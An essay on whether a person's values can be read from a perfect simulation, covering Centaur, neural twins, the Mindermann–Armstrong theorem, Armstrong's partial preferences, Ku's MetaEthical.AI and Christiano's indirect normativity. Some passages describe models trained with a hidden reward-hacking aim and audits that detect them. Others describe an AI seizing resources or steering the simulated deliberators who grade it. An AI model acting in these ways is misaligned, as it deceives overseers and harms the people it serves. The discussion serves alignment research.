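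Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions, what the participant has seen, and the participant's earlier choices and their results. Critics suspect that it relies too much on the earlier choices. For example, if someone has pressed the left button eight times out of ten, a model could predict another left press without knowing what the buttons do.

One way to test this is to remove the instructions and everything the participant saw, leaving only the past choices. If Centaur still predicts equally well, it didn't need to understand the task. Two groups of researchers ran versions of this test in 2025, each on four experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) extends the test to 32 experiments, and separately tests the effect of hiding a task's content while keeping its layout. A model that depended on past choices would be little use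 for predicting a decision Joan had never faced.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain how people think. Their example is the two-step task. A first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, and a second choice made there may earn a reward. Some people repeat a first choice that led to a reward. Others consider whether they reached the reward by the usual route or the rare one. Centaur's simulated participants divide between the two strategies in much the same proportions as real people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces this split without any explicit mechanism for looking ahead. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

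This is a strong objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind. It matters less to someone who only wants predictions, as long as they hold in new situations, but it is hard to be confident that they will without knowing the mechanism. The more basic problem for value recovery is that Centaur could pass that test by matching the proportions of each strategy while assigning every strategy to the wrong person.

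Centaur is best seen as a model of part of the shared design, such as how people typically learn from rewards and take risks. It learns about an individual only from that person's choices in the experiment, and it doesn't represent their life history or anatomy. When Peng and colleagues based their twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model Centaur is built on, or the format of their questions, may explain this.

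### Learning from neurons instead of answers

A model can also learn from recordings of a brain. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a digital twin of mouse visual cortex, which predicts how neurons respond to a video. They trained it on recordings from several mice watching natural scenes. In simplified form, the prediction for neuron n is

activity of n = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

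Each f measures some feature of the video, such as movement in a certain direction. The network learns these features from all the mice together. The weights w determine how strongly a neuron responds to each feature, and the researchers fit them to that neuron's recordings. For a new mouse, they could keep the features and fit new weights from a small amount of data.

The twin also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which are quite unlike natural scenes. Other researchers had mapped tissue from the mouse in the MICrONS project with an electron microscope. For that mouse, the twin could predict some anatomical properties of the neurons, including their cell types, from neural activity alone.

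This model separates what individuals share from what is particular to one of them more cleanly than any language model does. But the part particular to each mouse is how its visual neurons respond to images, and the recordings weren't designed to reveal what the mouse remembered or wanted. There is also a version of the baseline problem, because much of a visual neuron's activity depends on what is on the screen. A model could predict that activity well while missing everything the mouse had learned.

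An equivalent model of Joan would include only the few neurons that implants can record in people. If nothing reminded her of the river during the recording, the model could not capture the promise, even if the electrodes were right beside the synapses that held it.

### One model of brain, body and behaviour

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al.) proposes an "embodied digital twin", a single model that would learn from both neural recordings and behaviour, and would control a simulated body in a simulated environment. Unlike a model assembled from a wiring diagram, it wouldn't need a map of every synapse.

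Combining behavioural data with neural recordings should rule out models that fit only one of them. Joan might make her monthly payment because she is thinking about her father, or because she set it up years ago and has forgotten about it. Her bank records would look the same either way, but her brain activity when a statement arrived might differ. Neural recordings alone are ambiguous too, since researchers often need to see what an animal does next to tell what a burst of activity was for. The body adds another constraint, because the simulated animal changes what it sees when it turns its head, so the model has to keep producing sensible behaviour in response to its own actions.

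An embodied twin could therefore capture much of the shared design, some of the anatomy, and habits that show up often in the data, but not a memory that left no trace in it. Unlike a mouse, Joan can answer questions about what she wants, for as long as she is willing to talk. But researchers can't record her brain in anything like the detail they can get from a mouse, in which they can record tens of thousands of neurons.

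## Computing values from a finished model

Suppose the engineers have a simulation of Joan that is accurate down to the last synapse and always does what she would have done. They can pause it and inspect any part, but they still don't have her values. They have a list of numbers describing cells and connections, and none is labeled something like "how much she cares about the river". They could let the simulated Joan work out her own values, but suppose they would rather have a program that takes the simulation as input and returns her values without consulting her.

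The program would have to separate what Joan wants from how well she pursues it. If she misses a payment to the trust, the program must determine whether she forgot or stopped caring.

### The same choices from opposite values

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, forgetfulness and bias. If π is the person's policy, a planner and a reward function fit that person when

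p(R) = π

Suppose Joan has £100, which she can give to the river trust or spend on a holiday. She gives it to the trust. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for giving | Reward for the holiday | What Joan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Gives |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Gives |
| Indifferent: gives whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Gives |

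An AI trying to help Joan would competently pursue her reward function. It would give the money to the river under the rational explanation, book the holiday under the anti-rational one, and have no reason to do either under the indifferent one.

Watching Joan in more situations won't show which explanation is right. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation. Any reward function fits her behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the AI already knows the person's whole policy, which is what a perfect simulation would provide.

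The possible harm is large. Suppose the worst thing an AI could do to anyone, by that person's own values, would lose them 100 points. Whatever the AI does, Joan loses at least 50 points under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Favouring short programs, as the universal prior does, isn't enough to identify Joan's values. Running the shortest planner-reward pair that fits Joan gives her policy, and a short extra instruction turns that policy into a new pair, in which she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. The new pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest one. Changing the sign of both the reward R and the planner p also takes very few bits, and which of the two versions is shorter depends on the programming language.

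Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is probably much longer than these, because it has to specify which of Joan's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of Joan would need to include the size of such effects on her. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may judge differently when asked the questions in a different order.

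A critic replied that the argument would prove too much, because the same reasoning applies to physics. Anyone can explain the history of the universe with a "law" that exactly these events occur, yet physicists haven't given up on finding the real laws. The sensible account of Joan might be long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, if it describes how her brain generates it. Armstrong conceded that the formal case that short, absurd explanations exist is much stronger than the formal case that the sensible one is long.

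This criticism doesn't remove the problem with the signs. Physicists use their laws and starting conditions together, so a pair of minus signs that cancel would do no harm. But an AI helping Joan keeps her reward function and replaces her planner with a better one, so the signs no longer cancel. Designers could forbid the absurd explanations in the table, which Armstrong thinks would take only a couple of bits. But he thinks other explanations nearly as absurd would then fit, and designers would have to keep forbidding those until they had more or less written in the right answer by hand.

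People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and say that nobody can learn them from observation alone. Christiano similarly concludes that an AI inferring its user's goals from what the user says and does would need to know how people's choices go wrong, even if it had unlimited data.

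### Does it help to look inside?

The theorem is about policies, but a simulation contains much more than a policy, so engineers could check whether anything in Joan's brain ranks her options and then selects the worst. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) discusses what the theorem means in practice. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless somebody also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

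In a second post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge is the algorithm inside, including which parts affect which. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for what the parts do, such as "beliefs" or "preferences". A perfect simulation gives the engineers white-box knowledge of Joan, but they also need the labels.

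Even if her brain were much tidier than it is, with one part for beliefs and another for preferences, its structure wouldn't show which was which. Observations would feed into both parts, and both would feed into a third part that selects actions, so swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" would leave a diagram of the brain looking the same. The boundaries between the parts aren't fixed either. An engineer could shrink beliefs and preferences to two wires that merely pass signals along, and call the rest of the brain the action selector. This is almost exactly the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because nobody has to describe any boundaries.

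Researchers identified even the value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex by comparing neural activity with choices. The engineers might find a group of Joan's neurons that becomes active when someone mentions the river and makes her more likely to pay. Those neurons could represent love of the river, a belief that it is in danger, or guilt she would be glad to lose.

Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about how the labels should behave. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis. Each assumption rules out some labellings, but none is a perfect test. For example, Joan's belief that her father is dead changes no faster than her loyalty to him.

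It is unclear how many assumptions would be enough. A few labelled examples might give the program a rough idea of what a preference is, and it could then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. But preferences, beliefs and biases may share so many mechanisms that the examples don't generalise. Armstrong points out that a bias can look very much like a taste. A pleasant smell and an irrelevant number can both raise the price Joan would pay for a box of chocolates, but we call the first effect a preference and the second an error. Even reading all of psychology might not help the program tell them apart, because psychologists wrote for readers who already knew what a preference was.

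One reader, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their preferences should influence both, but many biases affect the two differently. Fred plans to kill Steve but doesn't approve of killing out of hatred, and that difference is evidence about his preferences. But it doesn't show on its own whether the behavior or the approval is mistaken. For example, a person who approves of frugality and enjoys expensive dinners may have the wrong principles.

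Another commenter thought simplicity might work better inside a system than the theorem implies. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, the change is easier to describe by switching which goal each team wants to score in than by rewriting every player's movements. Representing what the players want as a separate item would therefore help a program compress a description of the match. Armstrong replied that the best way to divide up a system for compression may not be the best way to isolate its preferences, but agreed that the question deserved experiments.

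In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and claims that having certain preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. The interpretation comes easily to us because evolution has equipped us to understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. A commenter, Veedrac, objected that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied it would be factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature: we can choose any scale, even one on which larger numbers mean colder, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong maintained that an outside observer without our kind of empathy wouldn't find any particular set of preferences in us.

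Veedrac seems right about agony. A theory in which Joan seeks suffering but keeps failing to get it would have to ignore most of what is known about pain. But agony is an easy case. The engineers also need to know how much of Joan's loyalty is love, how much is guilt, and whether the guilt should count, and no known physical measurement can settle those questions.

### Partial preferences

Armstrong's own proposal starts from what happens in a person's head when she compares two things. Joan imagines the river clean, then imagines it full of sewage, and judges the clean one better. She doesn't consider interest rates or the weather, which she assumes are the same in both cases. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, and *Partial preferences and models* defines it formally. Let y⁺ and y⁻ be two values of whatever the person is comparing, and let z stand for everything else. Her judgement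 is that

y⁺ + z is better than y⁻ + z, for every z

where the plus sign means combining the two into a complete world.

At any moment, Joan is making at most one such comparison. Armstrong therefore includes the ones she would make if something prompted her. *One step hypotheticals* gives examples of suitable prompts, including a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. She only has to think about the prompt, not answer it. The prompts must be short, because a long conversation could create preferences she didn't have before. A simulation would suit this well, because the engineers could give each prompt to a fresh copy so that no prompt could influence the next.

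To interpret the comparisons, the program must identify a pattern in Joan's brain that represents the river. Armstrong would test a candidate pattern by checking whether it predicts facts about the real river. He warns that someone who searched through enough patterns would find one that matched those facts by chance.

The program then generalises the partial preferences, weights each by how strongly the person feels it, and adds them up. Preferences about one's own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of the others. Suppose Fred wants Steve dead with a weight of 6 and wants not to be a killer with a weight of 5. With simple addition, the desire to kill Steve outweighs the desire not to be a killer. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If that belief halves the weight of his hatred, the totals are 3 against 5, and his computed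 values oppose killing Steve. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, the totals are 5.4 against 5, and his computed values include killing Steve.

Armstrong doesn't want meta-preferences to take priority automatically, because a vague wish to be consistent shouldn't override a man's love for a particular person. He hopes that people's own mental trade-offs will set most of the weights, and that strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, will prevent the worst results. Fred's case is less reassuring because the answer depends on a number that his brain may not contain.

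This approach avoids the theorem because it uses the brain's internal processes as well as its behaviour. It still needs the normative assumption that these mental comparisons are what we should count as preferences, and Armstrong acknowledges that nothing about the universe forces us to make it. He also argues that such an assumption can be much simpler than the values it finds. For example, a short program could search an artificial agent's code for one component that takes a history of events and returns a number, and another that uses the first to choose actions. If it confirmed that the agent really acts this way, it would report the first component as the agent's reward function, which may be thousands of times longer than the program itself. It would find nothing in a human brain, because brains don't have such neatly separated components. Armstrong hopes for a version designed around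 how people think, but nobody has written one.

Several critics doubt that the later steps would work. The philosopher and computer scientist Wei Dai gave the example of his own partial preference for positive conscious experiences. He can't tell which physical systems have them, so he can't extend the preference to all possible worlds, and he doesn't see how machine learning could. People try to settle such questions through philosophy, and he would want to understand how they do it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning can't yet do this, but thought the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what the thoughts refer to. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* compares its criticism to the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with plenty of computation tend to beat methods designed around researchers' own understanding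 of a problem.

Adding up weights also assumes that all of Joan's values fit on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured in a common unit. It also argues that preferences leave out the rich meaning of people's values. Joan's preference for paying over not paying doesn't include her idea of what a promise is, but what she would do if the trust closed depends on that idea.

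### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku set out to define the whole calculation precisely enough to program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduced her code in 2019, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines it in English. She thinks whole brain emulations would probably do in place of the complete causal model that the scheme assumes. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

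1. Describe the brain as a causal model, which specifies how each part affects the others and what would happen if something changed it.
2. Find the decision algorithm that best explains the brain, in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices.
3. Work out what those beliefs and preferences refer to.
4. Work out what the person would value if they followed their own standards for deciding what to value.
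5. Combine the results for different people.

Most of the theorem's difficulties arise at the second step. Let T be the rule that takes the brain from one state b to the next, D the corresponding rule of the decision algorithm, and h a translation from brain states into states of belief and desire. Ku requires that

h(T(b)) = D(h(b))

Suppose Joan's present brain state translates as "wants to protect the river and believes that paying the trust will do it", and that under D, someone in this condition pays. The brain's next state must then translate as a decision to pay. The translation must match D in this way for every state the brain could be in, including those it never reaches.

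A complicated enough translation could make almost any algorithm fit, so Ku adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the description of the brain's workings and explain as much as possible. Its beliefs should be consistent as probabilities, and its choices should be sensible ways of pursuing its desires. Philosophers call this last requirement charity. It excludes the anti-rational Joan, who always picks what she likes least. Charity also somewhat favors treating every mistake as something the person wanted. Compression has to counteract this, because a separate desire for each mistake makes the description longer. It is unknown whether the two criteria would balance correctly for a real brain. These criteria are also normative assumptions, but Ku states them explicitly, so others can examine them.

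In the fourth step, Ku looks for what she calls higher-order preferences, which are about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every way Joan's brain could continue from now on and combines the values of all these later Joans. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, it satisfies her own standards for decisions, and nothing unrelated to those standards has changed her values. A Joan who concludes after a quiet evening of thinking that promises to the dead still bind her would count for much more than one who gives up the river after a month of flattery from a property developer.

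The fifth step treats the compromise between people as something like a centre of gravity. Recovering one person's values doesn't require this step, although the program has already used the same kind of compromise between the later Joans. One reader asked how the program would choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku's version couldn't make that choice, because it ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another. She agreed to change it to rank gambles as well.

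No existing computer could run the program on a brain. Ku said its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential", and that about 42% of its procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones. Mitchell Porter, a long-standing participant in discussions of AI goals, welcomed the work but asked how many scientific breakthroughs people would need before they could "map each brain to its rational self's values". Ku asked him to name a function that nobody knew how to compute. The only one she knew of was the measure of compression, which an approximation could replace. Even if the code could be run, the results wouldn't settle whether its criteria pick out what we mean by values.

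### What Ku's critics said

One reader worried about the word "distortion", which Ku uses for the changes her program discounts. A trait that is a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another, and removing all of Joan's oddities might leave someone who is no longer Joan. Ku answered that distortions are only changes in value that don't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. The program would keep Joan's attachment to one particular river, even if it looked odd to others, unless she would drop it by her own standards.

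Wei Dai preferred Christiano's 2012 proposal, partly because it assumes less about what ethics is. He also said that people's moral views depend a great deal on what earns status in their group, and that some groups reward members for refusing to reconsider. He asked what the algorithm would do with someone who wants to freeze his views. Ku replied that competition for status is one more source of bias, and that her method follows only the correct reasoning from a person's standards. She thought Christiano's approach was more vulnerable to this problem because it simulates the entire person, biases included, and the simulated people might stagnate or gradually turn into somebody else.

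Her reply works if the wish to stop reflecting comes from outside the man's standards. If he sincerely believes it is wrong to question his faith, the wish is one of his standards, and an algorithm that follows those standards has no obvious reason to overrule it.

A third objection was that what a brain values may depend on the world outside it. A thermostat warms the room if its switch leads to a heater and cools it if the same switch leads to an air conditioner, and nobody can tell which by examining the thermostat alone. Two very similar brains might likewise seem to value different things if one is wired to a pleasure machine and the other is out gathering food. Ku thinks a brain can refer to outside things by description. Joan can think of the river as whatever caused certain sensations she remembers, and the simulation would contain that description. Which thing fits the description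 still depends on the world, so Ku's program needs a model of the world as well as the brain.

### Porter's case for the direct route

Porter had argued years earlier for doing this kind of work and against leaving it to simulated people. At the time, Christiano and others were discussing plans in which uploaded researchers, or an AI's estimate of them, would spend centuries of subjective time working out what a powerful AI should do. Porter summed up these plans as a line of imaginary code that makes a causal model of a researcher and then asks it to solve the problem. He thought they skipped both hard parts, since nobody knew how to make the model or had said how the researcher would find the answer.

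Porter asked readers to imagine wanting an AI to be friendly to roundworms. They would study how worms make decisions, work out what goals the worms effectively have, and build the AI accordingly, rather than upload a worm and wait for its advice. For humans, he would find out how people make decisions, identify the standards by which they judge their own decisions, and apply those standards to the decision process itself. Ku later tried to formalise something close to this, and Porter has since said he finds it conceivable that her scheme could be enough.

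One defender of the indirect plans would gladly have worked on values directly, but thought only the indirect approach had a workable starting point at the time.

Porter objected partly because he expected nonhuman AI to arrive before anyone could emulate a human brain, so a plan that began with emulation would come too late. That objection doesn't matter once a finished simulation exists. His other objection still applies, because a simulated researcher who has to say what people value will need to solve the problem that Armstrong and Ku have been working on. A worm is also an easier case than he suggests, because nobody has to worry about whether it would endorse its goals on reflection.

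### Why more detail can make values harder to find

A more accurate model of Joan does not always make her values easier to read. Suppose engineers build a model with one block of numbers labelled "preferences" and another labelled "beliefs", and adjust all the numbers until the model predicts her behaviour. If the model has only a few hundred numbers, the best predictions may well come from storing something like a preference for the river in the "preferences" block.

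With billions of numbers, the model can make better predictions about Joan by imitating her neurons, which aren't organized by the engineers' labels. Half of a simulated synapse might end up in the "preferences" block because there was room for it there, and someone who opened that block would find fragments of a simulated brain. Similarly, an observer who could follow every atom in Joan's head could predict what she does without mentioning her wishes.

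One suggested remedy is to penalise a description's length as well as its errors. If an extra billion bits predict only the exact timing of Joan's blinks, the penalty can exclude them, and a description in terms of wants and beliefs may then be the best one available. Somebody still has to choose how much weight to give length relative to error. The program will produce only "Joan likes rivers" if the length penalty is too heavy, and will go back to simulating neurons if it is too light.

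The form of answer the engineers ask for can also mislead them. Suppose they ask what share of the river money Joan would divert to a leaking roof. Half the time she thinks of her promise and diverts nothing, and the rest of the time she diverts all of it. The average is 50%, which she would never choose. Engineers can't assume that one number per topic can describe Joan's values, because her brain may not work in a way that makes such numbers meaningful.

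### Reading preferences from language models

Language models allow a partial test of this because their developers can read every weight, repeat any input exactly and change any part of the model. Engineers would have roughly the same access to Joan's simulation.

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. A single utility function explained more of the choices made by larger models. The researchers could also predict an outcome's utility from activity inside the model. But they assumed in the fitting that a model picks what it prefers, apart from random noise, which is an assumption about the planner. They then identified the internal activity by comparing it with the fitted utilities, so it isn't independent evidence that those utilities are correct.

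Ariba Khan and colleagues found in the same year that trivial changes to a question's layout could alter the values a model seemed to hold. Most people would call this a flaw in the model or the test, rather than evidence that the model cares about layout. That judgement is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong say we already hold.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit supposed quirks in the systems that score such models during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. In AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours, tools that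 examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but an AI investigator did best with tools that questioned the model from outside.

In both of these projects, the researchers could check the answers because they had planted the behaviour themselves, much as Liu and colleagues knew which memory they had tagged in their mice. Nobody planted Joan's values, so if a program read them from her simulation, there would be no known answers to check its results against.

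## Asking the simulated person

If the simulated Joan could say what her values are, nobody would need a program to recognise them. She knows what a promise is, and she knows whether she missed a payment because she forgot or because she stopped caring. She might still be wrong about herself, as Fred is about his reasons for wanting to kill Steve, so most versions of this plan give the simulated person plenty of time to think before answering. Those versions can't use a frozen model, because the simulated person would forget her own arguments.

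### Christiano's procedure

The version that Christiano published in 2012 has two parts: the mathematical Joan, and an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed. Neither exists physically. The AI's goal depends on what would happen if Joan sat down at this computer, which might go as follows:

1. She programs a pleasant place to live and work.
2. She recruits colleagues. These could be copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people she reconstructs by simulating worlds like Earth.
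3. The group studies what the AI should do, for as long as it likes, and may create minds quite unlike today's human ones.
4. The group outputs a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The number that the AI is told to raise is already fixed by a mathematical definition, but it can still depend on what the AI decides. Joan's group can use the computer to simulate the real world, including the AI, and give a high number if they approve of what the AI does there. The AI is like a student whose teacher can work out in advance exactly what she will write. Her grade may already be in the register, but she still has every reason to write a good essay. The group could also use the number to reward the AI for replacing itself with a different kind of AI.

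In the online discussion that followed, one reader worried that such a powerful computer might manipulate Joan, for example by altering her to make something easier to explain. Christiano answered that it is only an ordinary computer without limits, like the programming language Python with infinite memory. It runs what she types and has no aims of its own. This answer holds until she uses the computer to build an AI, at which point she has the same alignment problem as everyone else, though with more computing power and no deadline.

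She could also accidentally run a program that never finishes, and then the procedure would never output a number. Christiano would let her test programs with an automatic stop after, say, a million years, but he also wants her to be able to run programs for any length of time, so this safeguard can't be complete. Somebody suggested adding a command that reveals whether a program will ever finish. A mathematical definition can include such a command even though no real computer can have one.

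### Acting on a number nobody has computed

*Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea as a utility function. For any possible world w,

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI should take the action with the highest expected U, which it can estimate without ever running the simulation of Joan. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the AI is considering covering the river valley with computers. It thinks there is a 90% chance that Joan would score the result at 0 and a 10% chance that she would score it at 1, so the expected score is 0.1. If it expects a score of 0.6 from leaving the valley alone and learning more about people, it does that instead.

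*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can estimate that number well without counting, because a theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the integers below the limit is prime. There is no similar theorem about Joan for estimating U.

Christiano argued that an AI able to follow any reasoning people can follow would know at least as much about U as people do, including that it should avoid torturing anyone. Wei Dai was attacking this argument when he suggested replacing Joan's data with a hash. He doubted that even the original brain images would help a weak AI much, since it might not have enough computing power to turn them into a usable model of a person. Christiano replied that the AI could watch people or ask them, but this works only if the AI already understands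 that the formula refers to a person, and roughly which one. That is easier to imagine now that language models learn so much about people from text, but the definition does nothing to give the AI this understanding.

As with QACI, the AI has to act before it knows much about Joan's conclusion. More computers would help it find out, so it might seize the world's resources to build them and wreck things she cares about. One reply was that an AI clever enough to see the benefit of taking over should also be clever enough to do it without destroying anything. But an AI avoids destroying things only if it has some idea of what is worth keeping. If the definition stays too hard to understand, the AI might keep collecting resources indefinitely.

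### A century at the terminal

Another reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer one moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. He might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of him would do the same. The obvious remedies have side effects. Engineers can't remove boredom from a brain without changing the rest of it. Entertainment might distract the subject or change their values, and if the simulation ends once they answer, they may think mostly about dying.

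Christiano replied that the subject can use the computer to create a pleasant world and some company. This would solve the loneliness if Joan can do it. Copies of herself would be the easiest colleagues to make. To get other people, she might have to simulate whole worlds, including the suffering in them, and one critic thought no moral person would do that. She would probably want her father most, to ask him what he meant about the river, but a father reconstructed from her memories could tell her only what she already expects him to say.

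The reply also gives her the enormous job of creating a society, keeping it productive, and stopping everyone's values from drifting, including her own, before she can start on the moral question. Small early choices about where and how to live could affect all the later ones. Designing her own world might change her character as much as an untested psychedelic drug would. She might also fill that world with agreeable company and put off answering forever.

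Suppose each simulated year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that Joan's values change in a way she would now reject. Her chance of avoiding such a change is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, over a century, and less than 1 in 20,000 over ten thousand years. She could save a copy of herself on the first day and let it approve or reject later Joans' proposals. But the copy would have to judge arguments that took centuries to develop, made by later Joans who know exactly how to persuade her. If the copy rejected every argument she couldn't follow, Joan would gain little from the centuries of thinking.

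So Christiano's reply about isolation mostly holds, but drift remains a serious problem. The problem is worse if the engineers got Joan's update rules slightly wrong, because nobody could easily tell whether she had changed her mind or the simulation was faulty.

### Joan, her colleagues and the AI

Christiano himself noted that the subject would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, which would likely change her views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. He said his own views would change if this happened to him. A critic worried that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people may eventually notice this and have the AI serve them instead of people with bodies.

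Part of the difficulty is the word "I". When the living Joan says "I want to be comfortable when I'm old", she means herself, but the simulated Joan would say it with the same feeling and mean her simulated self. The AI would have to translate this into a wish about the living Joan, and nobody in the discussion explained how. The critic added that other indirect schemes, including coherent extrapolated volition, have the same problem, and this objection never got a good answer. The problem may matter less for Joan's promise about the river, because the promise is about one river in the real world, whichever Joan is speaking. Still, after a thousand years beside a perfect simulated river, the simulated Joan might feel she had kept her promise there.

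The AI might also influence the deliberation. It cares only about the number, which the simulated people control. They can't affect our world but the AI can, so one reader thought the two sides might make a deal in which the AI turned our world into a utopia. But the AI would do better if it could get the group to output something easy to maximise. It can't send them messages, but they may well simulate it to see what it does, and the simulated AI could try to persuade them.

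The reply was that the group takes no input from the AI at first, and needn't simulate it until they know how to do so safely. They would need the same caution with any dangerous AI they built themselves. This is a good answer for the early years, but later they have to examine the AI's behaviour closely enough to grade it. Christiano noted that they could watch it reasoning about them while they decided on the number. With unlimited time and computing power they might learn to examine it without being deceived, but nobody has shown how.

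### Would the conclusion be hers?

Suppose the deliberation goes well, and after 500 years the simulated Joan decides that promises to the dead don't bind anyone. It isn't clear that the AI has then learned what Joan valued. According to idealizing subjectivism, it has. *On the limits of idealized values* uses that name for the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have the right attitudes towards it under idealised conditions.

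The essay finds this view circular, indeterminate and passive, and Joan's case suggests why. Choosing the conditions already takes values, for instance in deciding whether she is more herself alone or in company. Different reasonable conditions might also lead to different conclusions. And if the living Joan waits to hear what her idealised self has decided, she is no longer making up her own mind. The essay concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as we choose to give them.

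*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a practical version of the same objection. Deciding what is right becomes a matter of deciding how long to run the simulation, and nobody has useful intuitions about that. If Joan favours the river in year 100, poor families in year 300 and the river again in year 900, the answer depends on when the simulation stops. The essay allows that her views might settle down, or that the right answer might be so conspicuous that nearly every line of thought leads to it. But it argues that this is too uncertain to bet the future on, because an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal to the extreme may produce a completely different world.

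Another critic argued that the deliberation could fail in ways we can already describe, such as through social pressure inside the group. If we would call those results mistakes, then we can't define a person's values as "whatever the simulated people conclude". This argument seems right about definitions, even though the simulated people could also anticipate those dangers and guard against them. Deliberation could still be a good way to estimate someone's values, and an AI that treated it as an estimate could give less weight to conclusions that the living Joan would find hard to accept.

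### Shorter thoughts and more familiar people

One way to limit drift is to let nobody think for long. In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer any question she asks it. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on. Suppose each Joan works for one day and asks ten questions, down to six levels below the first Joan. The first Joan's answer then draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁶ days of work, or about 1.1 million. That is more than 3,000 years, but no Joan thinks for more than a day. However, each has to pass on what she has learned in writing, and some insights may take longer than a day to reach or be hard to write down. Christiano called it the best precise model he had of a person's enlightened judgement, but also "pretty problematic".

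He changed the plan again in 2021, as part of his work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't see it for themselves. For example, if an AI knows that someone has tampered with a security camera, it should say so, however normal the picture looks. If researchers could solve this problem for questions that people can understand, Joan's values could guide an AI as follows:

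1. The AI tells her what might happen to her over the next 24 hours, and she judges only that.
2. She chooses who should decide next. This is normally tomorrow's Joan, but it could be someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.
3. That person chooses the next one in the same way, and this repeats many times.
4. Eventually the chain reaches people who understand enough to judge the far future. The AI acts today according to what they would want.

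Christiano told Dai that he made the change mainly because of Dai's objection that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the 2012 definition. The new version relies on predictions about ordinary people and what will happen in the world, which the AI should be good at anyway. A lesser reason was that the people in the 2012 version live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In the new version, they live in the real world with an AI protecting them. Ideally, none of them could tell that they were hypothetical.

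Dai asked whether the chain might lead to strange futures that the AI considers very unlikely and has no practical need to understand. Christiano wants to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. Dai also asked how people far in the future could advise on today's decision without learning that their own world was hypothetical. Christiano answered that they would say only what they wanted for their own future, and nobody would ask them about today. If the AI couldn't provide what they wanted, perhaps because it had failed to gather enough resources, this would count against the path that led there.

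He admitted this doesn't fully work. Someone in year 50 might discover that the AI did something terrible in year 2. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different path and her world will never exist, so she has a reason to say everything is fine. He didn't know how to fix this, but he thought other schemes avoided such problems only by being vague about what "values" means.

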